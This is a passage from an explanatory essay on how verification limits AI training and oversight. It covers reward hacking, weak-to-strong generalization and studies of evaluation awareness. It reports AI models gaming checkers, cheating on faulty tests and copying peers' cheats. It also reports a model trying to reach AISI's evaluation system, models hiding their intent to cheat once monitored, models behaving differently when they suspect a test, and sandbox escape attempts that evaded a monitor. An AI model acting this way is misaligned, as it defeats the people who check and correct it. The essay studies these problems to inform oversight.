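This has allowed forecasters to adopt AI models based on their results. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model had also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts that season, up to 6 September. By five days out, its average error was 30% smaller. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts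 did.

Part of one season contains few storms, so the exact size of this lead could be partly due to luck. Wind speed is also harder to measure than position, so the comparison of wind speeds is noisier. Track error doesn't measure rainfall, flooding or whether people left in time.

The check also comes after people have had to act on the forecast. Officials must decide whether to evacuate a city before they know where the storm will go. They can rely on a model because it has been right about many earlier storms and the next storm will probably resemble some of them. A supervisor can build a similar record for any AI system whose work repeatedly produces clear results. She can't do so for a decision nobody has faced before, or if the system might behave differently when the stakes are higher.

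### Drugs and the price of waiting

Many ideas in medicine are quick to propose and slow to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to suggest and would take years to test. Drug candidates also take longer to test than to propose. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization's industry study *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) found that 7.9% of candidates that entered human trials won approval in the United States, and that approval took 10.5 years on average.

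Trials are slow partly because patients differ so much. Suppose 10% of patients with some disease die within a year, and a new drug would reduce this to 8%. One patient's survival says almost nothing about the drug. A standard approximation gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups, one taking the drug and one taking a placebo:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The constant 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one when the drug does nothing. With rates of 10% and 8%, each group needs about 3,200 patients. If the drug reduced the death rate only to 9%, each group would need about 13,500. AI can reduce the number of failed trials by proposing better candidate drugs, but it can't shorten a year of follow-up.

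Researchers would like a faster sign that a drug works, such as a blood test or a heart recording. In the 1980s doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because these were known to go with a higher risk of sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two of these drugs. The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment worked by the quick measure. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

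The heart recordings were accurate, but doctors had wrongly assumed that what the recordings measured would lead to fewer deaths, and only a trial that counted deaths revealed the mistake. Even a trial like this can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 or appears after 20 years, so doctors and regulators keep watching for such effects after approval.

### The A-Lab dispute

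In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* described a robotic laboratory that seemed to make checking fast in chemistry as well. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days of continuous work. The targets were compounds predicted by computer to be stable. AI models proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products.

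The A-Lab checked its products automatically using X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the lab's software compared each product's pattern with the one expected for the target. If the target seemed to make up most of the sample, the attempt counted as a success. If not, the system could try another recipe without waiting for a chemist.

In March 2024 Leeman, Liu and colleagues published a critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, the software's analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable, and some of its matches were poor enough for a trained person to reject.

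Leeman and colleagues also found a problem with the predictions. The computer had given each element in a compound its own set of positions in the crystal, but in real materials two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the disordered version is often a material that chemists already know. Leeman's team judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered materials. The software could not have detected this, because it compared the patterns with the ordered structures that the computer had predicted.

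Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the system had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The two sides were partly arguing about different achievements. The robots planned and carried out hundreds of experiments with little help, which is useful even if the products were familiar. But the paper also claimed that the compounds were new, and nobody can establish that from an X-ray pattern without knowing well what chemists have already made.

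The A-Lab's check was fast enough to keep up with the robots, whereas experienced chemists had to examine each product by hand for the critique. A laboratory that makes thousands of compounds could not check them all this way, but it could send chemists either a random sample, to estimate how often the software is wrong, or the most important products, to catch the most serious mistakes. Either way, it would need people who can analyze crystals better than its software can.

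## Training against a checker, and learning to fool it

The A-Lab used its X-ray software to judge finished samples. Developers can also use an automatic check to train a model, and the check's mistakes then affect what the model produces.

### From scores to learning

Take a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. A common form of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the problem, say eight. They differ because it picks each word partly at random.
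2. A program compares each final number with an answer key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average score from each score. If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive figures become more probable and answers with negative figures become less probable.
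5. The cycle starts again with another problem.

The adjustment for each answer follows a simple rule:

change in the model ∝ (score − average score) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to problem x. The last term is the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that raises this probability fastest. A negative figure reverses that direction.

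Every word in an answer gets the same credit, so if a solution contains two errors that cancel out, training makes both errors more likely along with the rest of the solution. If all eight answers are wrong, every figure in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, all eight answers are wrong 99% of the time.

None of these steps requires anyone who can solve the problem. A schoolchild with the answer key would mark the answers as well as a professor, and training would produce the same model, because the algorithm receives only the ones and zeros. The supervisor's skill affects training only through the accuracy of the check, so a weak supervisor with a reliable check can train a system that far outperforms her. However, the algorithm can't correct errors in the check.

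### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His "verifier's law" also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
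- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a developer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei's explanation is that neural networks learn through very many small adjustments. When a task meets these conditions, developers can make many adjustments quickly and base each on an informative score.

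The last condition matters most on very hard problems. AlphaEvolve could improve its hexagon packings gradually because a slightly smaller hexagon got a slightly better score. Factoring a 2048-bit number meets the first four conditions, but finding two numbers whose product is close to the target is not useful progress toward finding the factors. Wei points out that developers can average pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a graded score. This helps if the model solves some of the problems, but not if the developer cares about a single problem that the model has never solved.

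The law is hard to refute as Wei words it, because when AI fails at an easily checked task, the task may be impossible or AI may solve it later. Wei also predicts a "jagged edge", with AI becoming much better at verifiable tasks than at others, and this is easier to test.

### How uneven progress has been

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% 14 months later. Epoch revised the problems in between, but the changes are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

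Progress on tasks judged by opinion is harder to measure. In Anthropic's comparison of researchers' and models' ideas for the next step in an investigation, the best model's win rate rose by 13 points in five months. The two figures measure different things, so the apparently slower rise doesn't necessarily mean slower progress. A model could get much better at research yet win only somewhat more often, particularly if the judge can't recognise its best ideas.

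METR's study of code review gives a fairer comparison, because the same model did the same tasks under two standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle much longer tasks when success meant passing tests than when it meant getting maintainers' approval. This is some evidence for Wei's prediction, though only from one model that is now old.

Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he also thinks a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers therefore have few measures of the tasks on which he expects AI to lag, so AI could improve at them without anyone being able to show it.

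### Rubrics and model graders

Developers are trying to extend this kind of training to more tasks. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or thorough tests. A rubric can help in a similar way when a task has no single right answer.

Suppose a model has to explain a diagnosis to a patient. A doctor requires the explanation to name the illness, describe the treatment, list the symptoms that need urgent care and avoid unexplained jargon. A second model checks these four criteria, and an explanation that meets three of them scores 0.75. The criteria turn a matter of opinion into a task that can be scored quickly and cheaply, with partial credit. But the scores track quality only if the doctor chose the right criteria and the grader applies them properly. For example, an explanation could meet all four criteria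 and still frighten the patient.

DeepSeek's V4 already learns from rubric grades that it gives itself, and FrontierCode's maintainers needed more than 40 hours per task to write criteria they trusted. Model graders can be very good at spotting rule-breaking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 code submissions that had passed a test by forbidden means. But nobody had trained the models that wrote the code to get past this reviewer.

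A grader's score can also depend on how an answer is worded. Razin and colleagues compared two ways of turning a language model into a reward model. An explicit reward model uses an extra component to convert its internal representation of an answer into a score. An implicit one calculates the score from how much training has changed the probability of the answer's words, as in the experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. When they paraphrased or translated the answers, the explicit models usually ranked them more accurately than the implicit ones.

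The implicit models did worse because they depend on particular words. Training can raise the score of one answer but leave the score of another with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. When the researchers changed the subject to mathematics or code instead, the implicit models did as well or better. A developer who trains against a grader therefore needs to know which changes confuse it, because if the grader is sensitive to wording, a model can raise its score just by rewording its answers.

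### Why optimisation changes the check

If 5% of a model's answers are correct, a checker that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones will accept as many wrong answers as correct ones. Training can increase the share of wrong answers it accepts, because an accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

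Suppose training raises the share of wrong answers that pass from 5% to 20%, while 5% of all answers remain correct. Out of 1,000 answers, an average of 47.5 correct ones still pass, but so do 190 wrong ones, so only a fifth of the answers that pass are now correct. The pass rate has risen from 9.5% to almost 24%, and a developer who looks only at that rate will think the model has become more than twice as good.

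Training doesn't always favor wrong answers. If it strengthened correct and incorrect passing answers equally, both would become more common, but they would still pass in equal numbers. Wrong answers come to make up a larger share of passing answers when they are easier to learn. A model must work out each correct program separately, but it may be able to use one trick, such as detecting the test and printing the expected output, on thousands of problems.

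The incentive to cheat is strongest when a task has no honest solution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that no damage resulted. It found other attempts to cheat as well, and considers its count a lower bound because the monitor used to find them may have missed some.

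### Learning to mislead hurried reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it used small models, with 7 billion parameters. In one training task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

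For the programming task, the researchers first watched how people check code. Their subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general human preferences between chatbot answers.

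Human reviewers then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers checked these judgments against answers agreed on by readers with no time limit, and against an average of 34 tests per program.

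| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. Programming reviewers put in slightly more effort than before, spending longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing more tests. But the wrong programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so reviewers had to rely on tests, which those programs often passed. On the reading task, the trained model invented statistics and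 quotations that people found more convincing than the untrained model's inventions.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that flaws in the set-up probably caused much of this effect. In the reading task, the training code cut each text to 482 tokens, although the texts averaged about 5,000. The model could rarely find the answer in what remained, and the reward model saw none of the text, so the model could do no better than guess and argue well. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

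The critics then repeated the training on general preferences with a newer model that could read the whole text, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the text too. Accuracy now rose significantly along with the reward. Missing text may not explain the whole difference, because when the critics removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell sharply, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how reviewers would have judged the corrected model.

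Wen's team replied that it had withheld the text from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to read it, and that many developers cut off long inputs. Withholding the text is a fair way to model a hurried supervisor, but it doesn't reflect standard practice in a well-equipped laboratory.

The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if that explained most of the effect. The mechanism is also straightforward, since training rewarded code that passed a couple of simple tests, and the models learned to write such code. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on the true standard of correctness instead became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

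### Cheating that spreads without training

A check can also encourage cheating after training has finished. In November 2026, Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

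When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When this sentence was added to the instructions for agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the teams' instructions, 4 of 68 did.

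In later rounds, agents could read a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw that the check had accepted a cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The models' weights did not change, so the agents learned to cheat from the record rather than through training.

Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been caught. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. The AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats labelled nearly all the others as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated.

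Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission to cheat, which fits the strong effect of the labels. The record also showed agents how to pass the test, because every honest solution failed and the cheat was the only code in the record that passed. This would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. If developers later train on work that the check accepted, such copying could also fill the training data with cheats.

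In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Warnings worked much less well after a check had accepted the cheat. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record carried no label.

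On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models resist copying cheats may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

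### When a model suspects a test

Training against checks may also make models reason more about the checks themselves. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the abilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. They tracked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. On a set of such tests, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks.

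The model also wrote more about hidden graders and what they might reward. In one scenario, such remarks became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The increase did not lead to cheating in training, where successful reward hacking remained very rare. Still, a model that can infer how it will be graded has an advantage whenever the grade differs from what the developer wants.

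Current models suspect tests far more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

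If an unsafe model can suspect that it is being tested, its good behaviour in a test can be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 99% of the time, and an unsafe one that suspects nothing passes 20% of the time. One pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 2%. But if an unsafe model suspects the test in 96% of runs and behaves exactly like a safe one in those runs, one pass lowers the chance only to 9.7%, and ten passes in a row lower it only to about 7%.

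That is the worst case, because a model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic asks Claude to do so in its constitution. The evidence on how often suspicion changes behaviour is mixed:

- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing signs of test awareness from a model's reasoning increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding them reduced it.
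- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar results, but also an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had small effects at most.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, upwards if the description was correct and downwards if it was wrong.

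A test can thus make a model look either worse or better than it is, depending on what the model thinks the test measures. Either way, developers need to know how large the effect is. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer, or by how much.

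Developers can make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model continue them. This should work best for ordinary requests, because real conversations seldom contain the high-stakes opportunities that developers most want to test, so developers have to invent those. When AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 did so unprompted, but when asked, every model tested could reliably tell the invented scenarios from real use.

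### Repairing the check

Developers can repair a check between rounds of training. They search the answers that passed for wrong ones, correct the check and train again. If the appointments function fails on appointments that run past midnight, a programmer can add a test for that case. Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof an hour after receiving the report. If repairs bring the false acceptance rate back down from 20% to 5%, the share of passing answers that are correct returns to half, or higher if training has also made correct answers more common.

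To repair a check, however, developers need a better way to judge at least a sample of the answers. Wen and colleagues had one because they could run all the tests. If they had instead asked their reviewers to audit 100 of the trained model's wrong programs, the reviewers would have accepted about 48. Experts with more time would catch more, but they can't help much if the work is beyond them too, so repairs become less dependable as the work gets harder to supervise.

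A checker can also fail when developers train a model directly against it. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating but stopped writing down their intention to cheat. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn concealment even if developers penalise only their final actions, and that this concealment carries over to new tasks.

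Concealment can look like successful training. In one test scenario, a model records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and has a reason to falsify them. Between the end of the stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and o3's release, misconduct in this scenario fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders and oversight. In another scenario, both figures rose over the same period.

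One precaution is to keep some checks out of training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use models' written reasoning this way, to test other detection methods while the reasoning is still readable. A check kept out of training stays informative for longer, but it can still lose value if developers release only the models that pass it, because this selects models that fool the check along with those that deserve to pass.

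Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

AISI also tested a monitor that had access only to a model's actions while the model tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the model can do. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

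## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Developers can fix a faulty check only if someone can spot its mistakes. If nobody can, developers have to train on flawed judgements and hope the model ends up better than its supervisor. In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested whether this can happen, using a small model as the supervisor.

### The experiment of 2023

The experiment has four steps:

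1. Take a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, and train a small model on half of the examples.
2. Have the small model label the other half. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Train a much larger model on those labels, without showing it any true answers.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on the true answers, to find out how well it could have done.

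Researchers call the small model the teacher and the larger one the student. The accuracy of the copy trained on true answers is the ceiling. A student that merely copied its teacher would be exactly as accurate as the teacher. If it does better, this is weak-to-strong generalization, and the usual measure of it is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 74%. The student has gained 14 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.7. It is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the teacher.

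Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not been post-trained. Training the largest took roughly ten million times as much compute as training the smallest. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the experimental design.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, all turned into yes-or-no questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | The confidence loss, which raised it to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
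| Chess puzzles, where the model picks the best move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Bootstrapping through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling, where the model predicts which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without their ratings, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

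Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers use human judgements. Burns and colleagues did not train a chatbot against their reward models, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a reward model built from weak labels would remain reliable when used that way.

The confidence loss addresses an obvious problem with plain training, which pulls the student towards the teacher's label even where the student has good reason to disagree. It replaces the label with a mixture:

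target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the teacher gives a review a 0.6 probability of being favourable and the student gives it 0.1, plain training pulls the student towards 0.6. With α at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded to 0, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, so the student hardly moves. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns from the teacher's labels at first, then increasingly from its own rounded answers. The cut-off for rounding shifts so that half the answers in each batch count as yes, which makes sense only if about half the true answers are yes.

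The method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It also reinforces whatever the student is confident about, including its mistakes, so it depends on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the teacher.

A high PGR doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a one-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before any training on the task and 81.2% after training on true labels. By the formula, the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81. Training it on randomly chosen weak labels raised its score to 74.7%, a PGR of 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress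 from the untrained student's score, and by that measure the weak labels recovered only 12% of the possible gain. Burns and colleagues had found the same problem in chess, where some large students trained by very weak teachers played worse than the same models without that training.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

The main explanation is that the student has already learned most of what it needs. A large model trained on millions of reviews probably represents whether a review is favourable, so the weak labels only have to indicate that this property, among the many it can represent, is the one to report.

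*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on snapshots of two models saved during pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Teachers of about one billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or less harmful. Students built on the earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 or so of Pythia's, failed to beat their teacher. Students built on later snapshots did beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off. The method partly guarantees this result, because the researchers trained only a final layer on top of each frozen snapshot, so a student could use only what the model had already learned in pretraining. But they also found that success depended on how easily the right answer could be extracted from the model's internal activity with a linear formula, and that this was a better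 predictor of success than the model's general skill at predicting text.

Their mathematical analysis assumes a much simpler setting, in which the data vary mostly along one direction, a standard statistical method for finding that direction stands in for pretraining, and the teacher's bias is bounded. Under these assumptions, a student that starts from random settings learns nothing useful from the available data, even with true labels. A student that starts close enough to the right answer gets closer, but the teacher's bias limits how close it can get.

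Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student has less knowledge in one respect. Their student, a two-layer network, starts with the rough location of each task's key feature but not the feature itself. Weak labels let it find the feature with a number of examples that depends on the size of the region it has to search, not the size of the whole input. It also keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which ordinary training can destroy when the tasks are similar. However, the proof needs a teacher that is already closely aligned with the target, and it does not guarantee that the student's error on that feature will be smaller than the teacher's. The result is therefore a better explanation of how weak labels can bring out latent knowledge than of how a student outperforms its teacher on the task.

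Whether a student can outperform its teacher depends partly on the teacher's errors. Suppose someone measures how far a spring stretches under a hundred different weights and misreads the ruler slightly each time, sometimes high and sometimes low. A straight line drawn through the readings will be closer to the truth than most of the readings, because it can't follow all the misreadings. A teacher's scattered errors can cancel out in a similar way if the true rule is easy for the student to fit and the errors are not. Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, even though a larger model should be able to fit any errors more easily.

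Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put this exactly for students that learn by fitting a linear formula to fixed features. In the simplest case,

student's error = floor + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

where the floor is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, and all errors are mean squared errors. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and the floor is 2. If the student can represent only 1 of those 5, its error is 3 and it beats the teacher. If it can represent 4 of them, its error is 6 and it would have been better to use the teacher. The teacher's accuracy is the same in both cases, so accuracy alone can't tell a developer which teacher to choose.

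Other theorists study how large the improvement can be, mostly in random-feature networks. In these networks, the first layer stays at its random starting values and only the last layer learns, so a "stronger" model simply has more random features. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. The result holds for a particularly simple kind of target and assumes that certain random quantities behave like Gaussian ones. It also requires stopping training at the right time, since the improvement is smaller or disappears at other stopping times.

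*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) distinguishes two parts of a teacher's error that a student can reduce. Variance is the part that comes from the particular examples the teacher trained on. When variance makes up most of the teacher's error, a suitably tuned student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data and models grow. Bias is the error the teacher would make whatever examples it saw. A student can reduce bias only under narrower conditions, including having more features than its teacher.

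These models are all far simpler than a language model, and several produce the effect without any pretraining. They show how a student can outperform its teacher, but developers can't use them to predict the size of the improvement.

### When the student learns the mistakes

If the ruler in the spring example is a centimetre short, every reading is wrong in the same direction, so the line fitted to them is wrong too.

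Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study errors of this kind. A standard example is telling cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a weak teacher may partly learn to recognise the background, and will then repeatedly mislabel cows on sand. In their analysis, which again assumes linear learners, the result depends on how common such untypical photographs are in the data that trained the teacher and in the data it labels for the student. The student beats its teacher, given enough labels, when the two shares are equal. Its advantage shrinks with the square of any difference between them, and it may do no better than the teacher however many labels it gets.

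Tests on image benchmarks supported the theory. Liu and colleagues also partly remedied the problem by training the student a second time on only the examples it was most confident about, which gave consistent gains across ten teacher-student pairs.

In practice, the data a teacher learned from will often differ from the data it labels. A teacher that learned from one hospital's X-rays may have to label another's, and people who supervise advanced AI will be judging harder work than they learned to judge. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data change in this way, plain weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its teachers. Their method, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each. On shifted data it did over 30% better than the alternatives, and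 it gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. However, it needs at least one teacher that can handle the new data, and there may be no human supervisor who can.

Training on too many weak labels can also hurt the student. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should produce a perfect copy of the teacher, and so a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Their students began to learn the teachers' errors before completing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that point required true labels.

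Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculate how many labels a student can use before more of them hurt, when teacher and student are the same kind of linear model and both train until they fit their data exactly. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with too many it picks up the teacher's noise. In between, it can outperform the teacher even though the teacher has no disadvantage. When the student has more features than the teacher, too many labels sometimes still hurt. In other cases the number of features restrains the student instead, and extra labels only help.

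They cite experiments with language models as evidence that the limit is real. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students on teachers' word-by-word predictions, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Some students outperformed smaller teachers, but the advantage faded as the amount of teacher-labelled text grew, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

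Those students learned only from the teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) mixed the teacher's predictions with the actual next words of the text and found that some weak teachers then helped. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point, but made it slightly worse at predicting text. The weakest teachers made it worse at everything. Lu and Liu tried six mixtures and chose the best for each type of evaluation, so part of this small gain may be luck. The real text also supplied true labels, which a developer would not have for work that nobody can judge.

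Uzunoğlu and colleagues try to remove the bad labels instead. They train a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activity, how likely the teacher's answer is to be right. The student then learns only from the answers with the highest estimates. Their 13-billion-parameter student reached 80.9% this way, against 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% with true ones. In six of eight pairings on these questions, the filtered labels did at least as well as true ones. But the filter has to learn from questions with known answers. After training on one set of multiple-choice questions, it worked on several others, and did less well when moved between types of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

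### Nine Claude agents take on the problem

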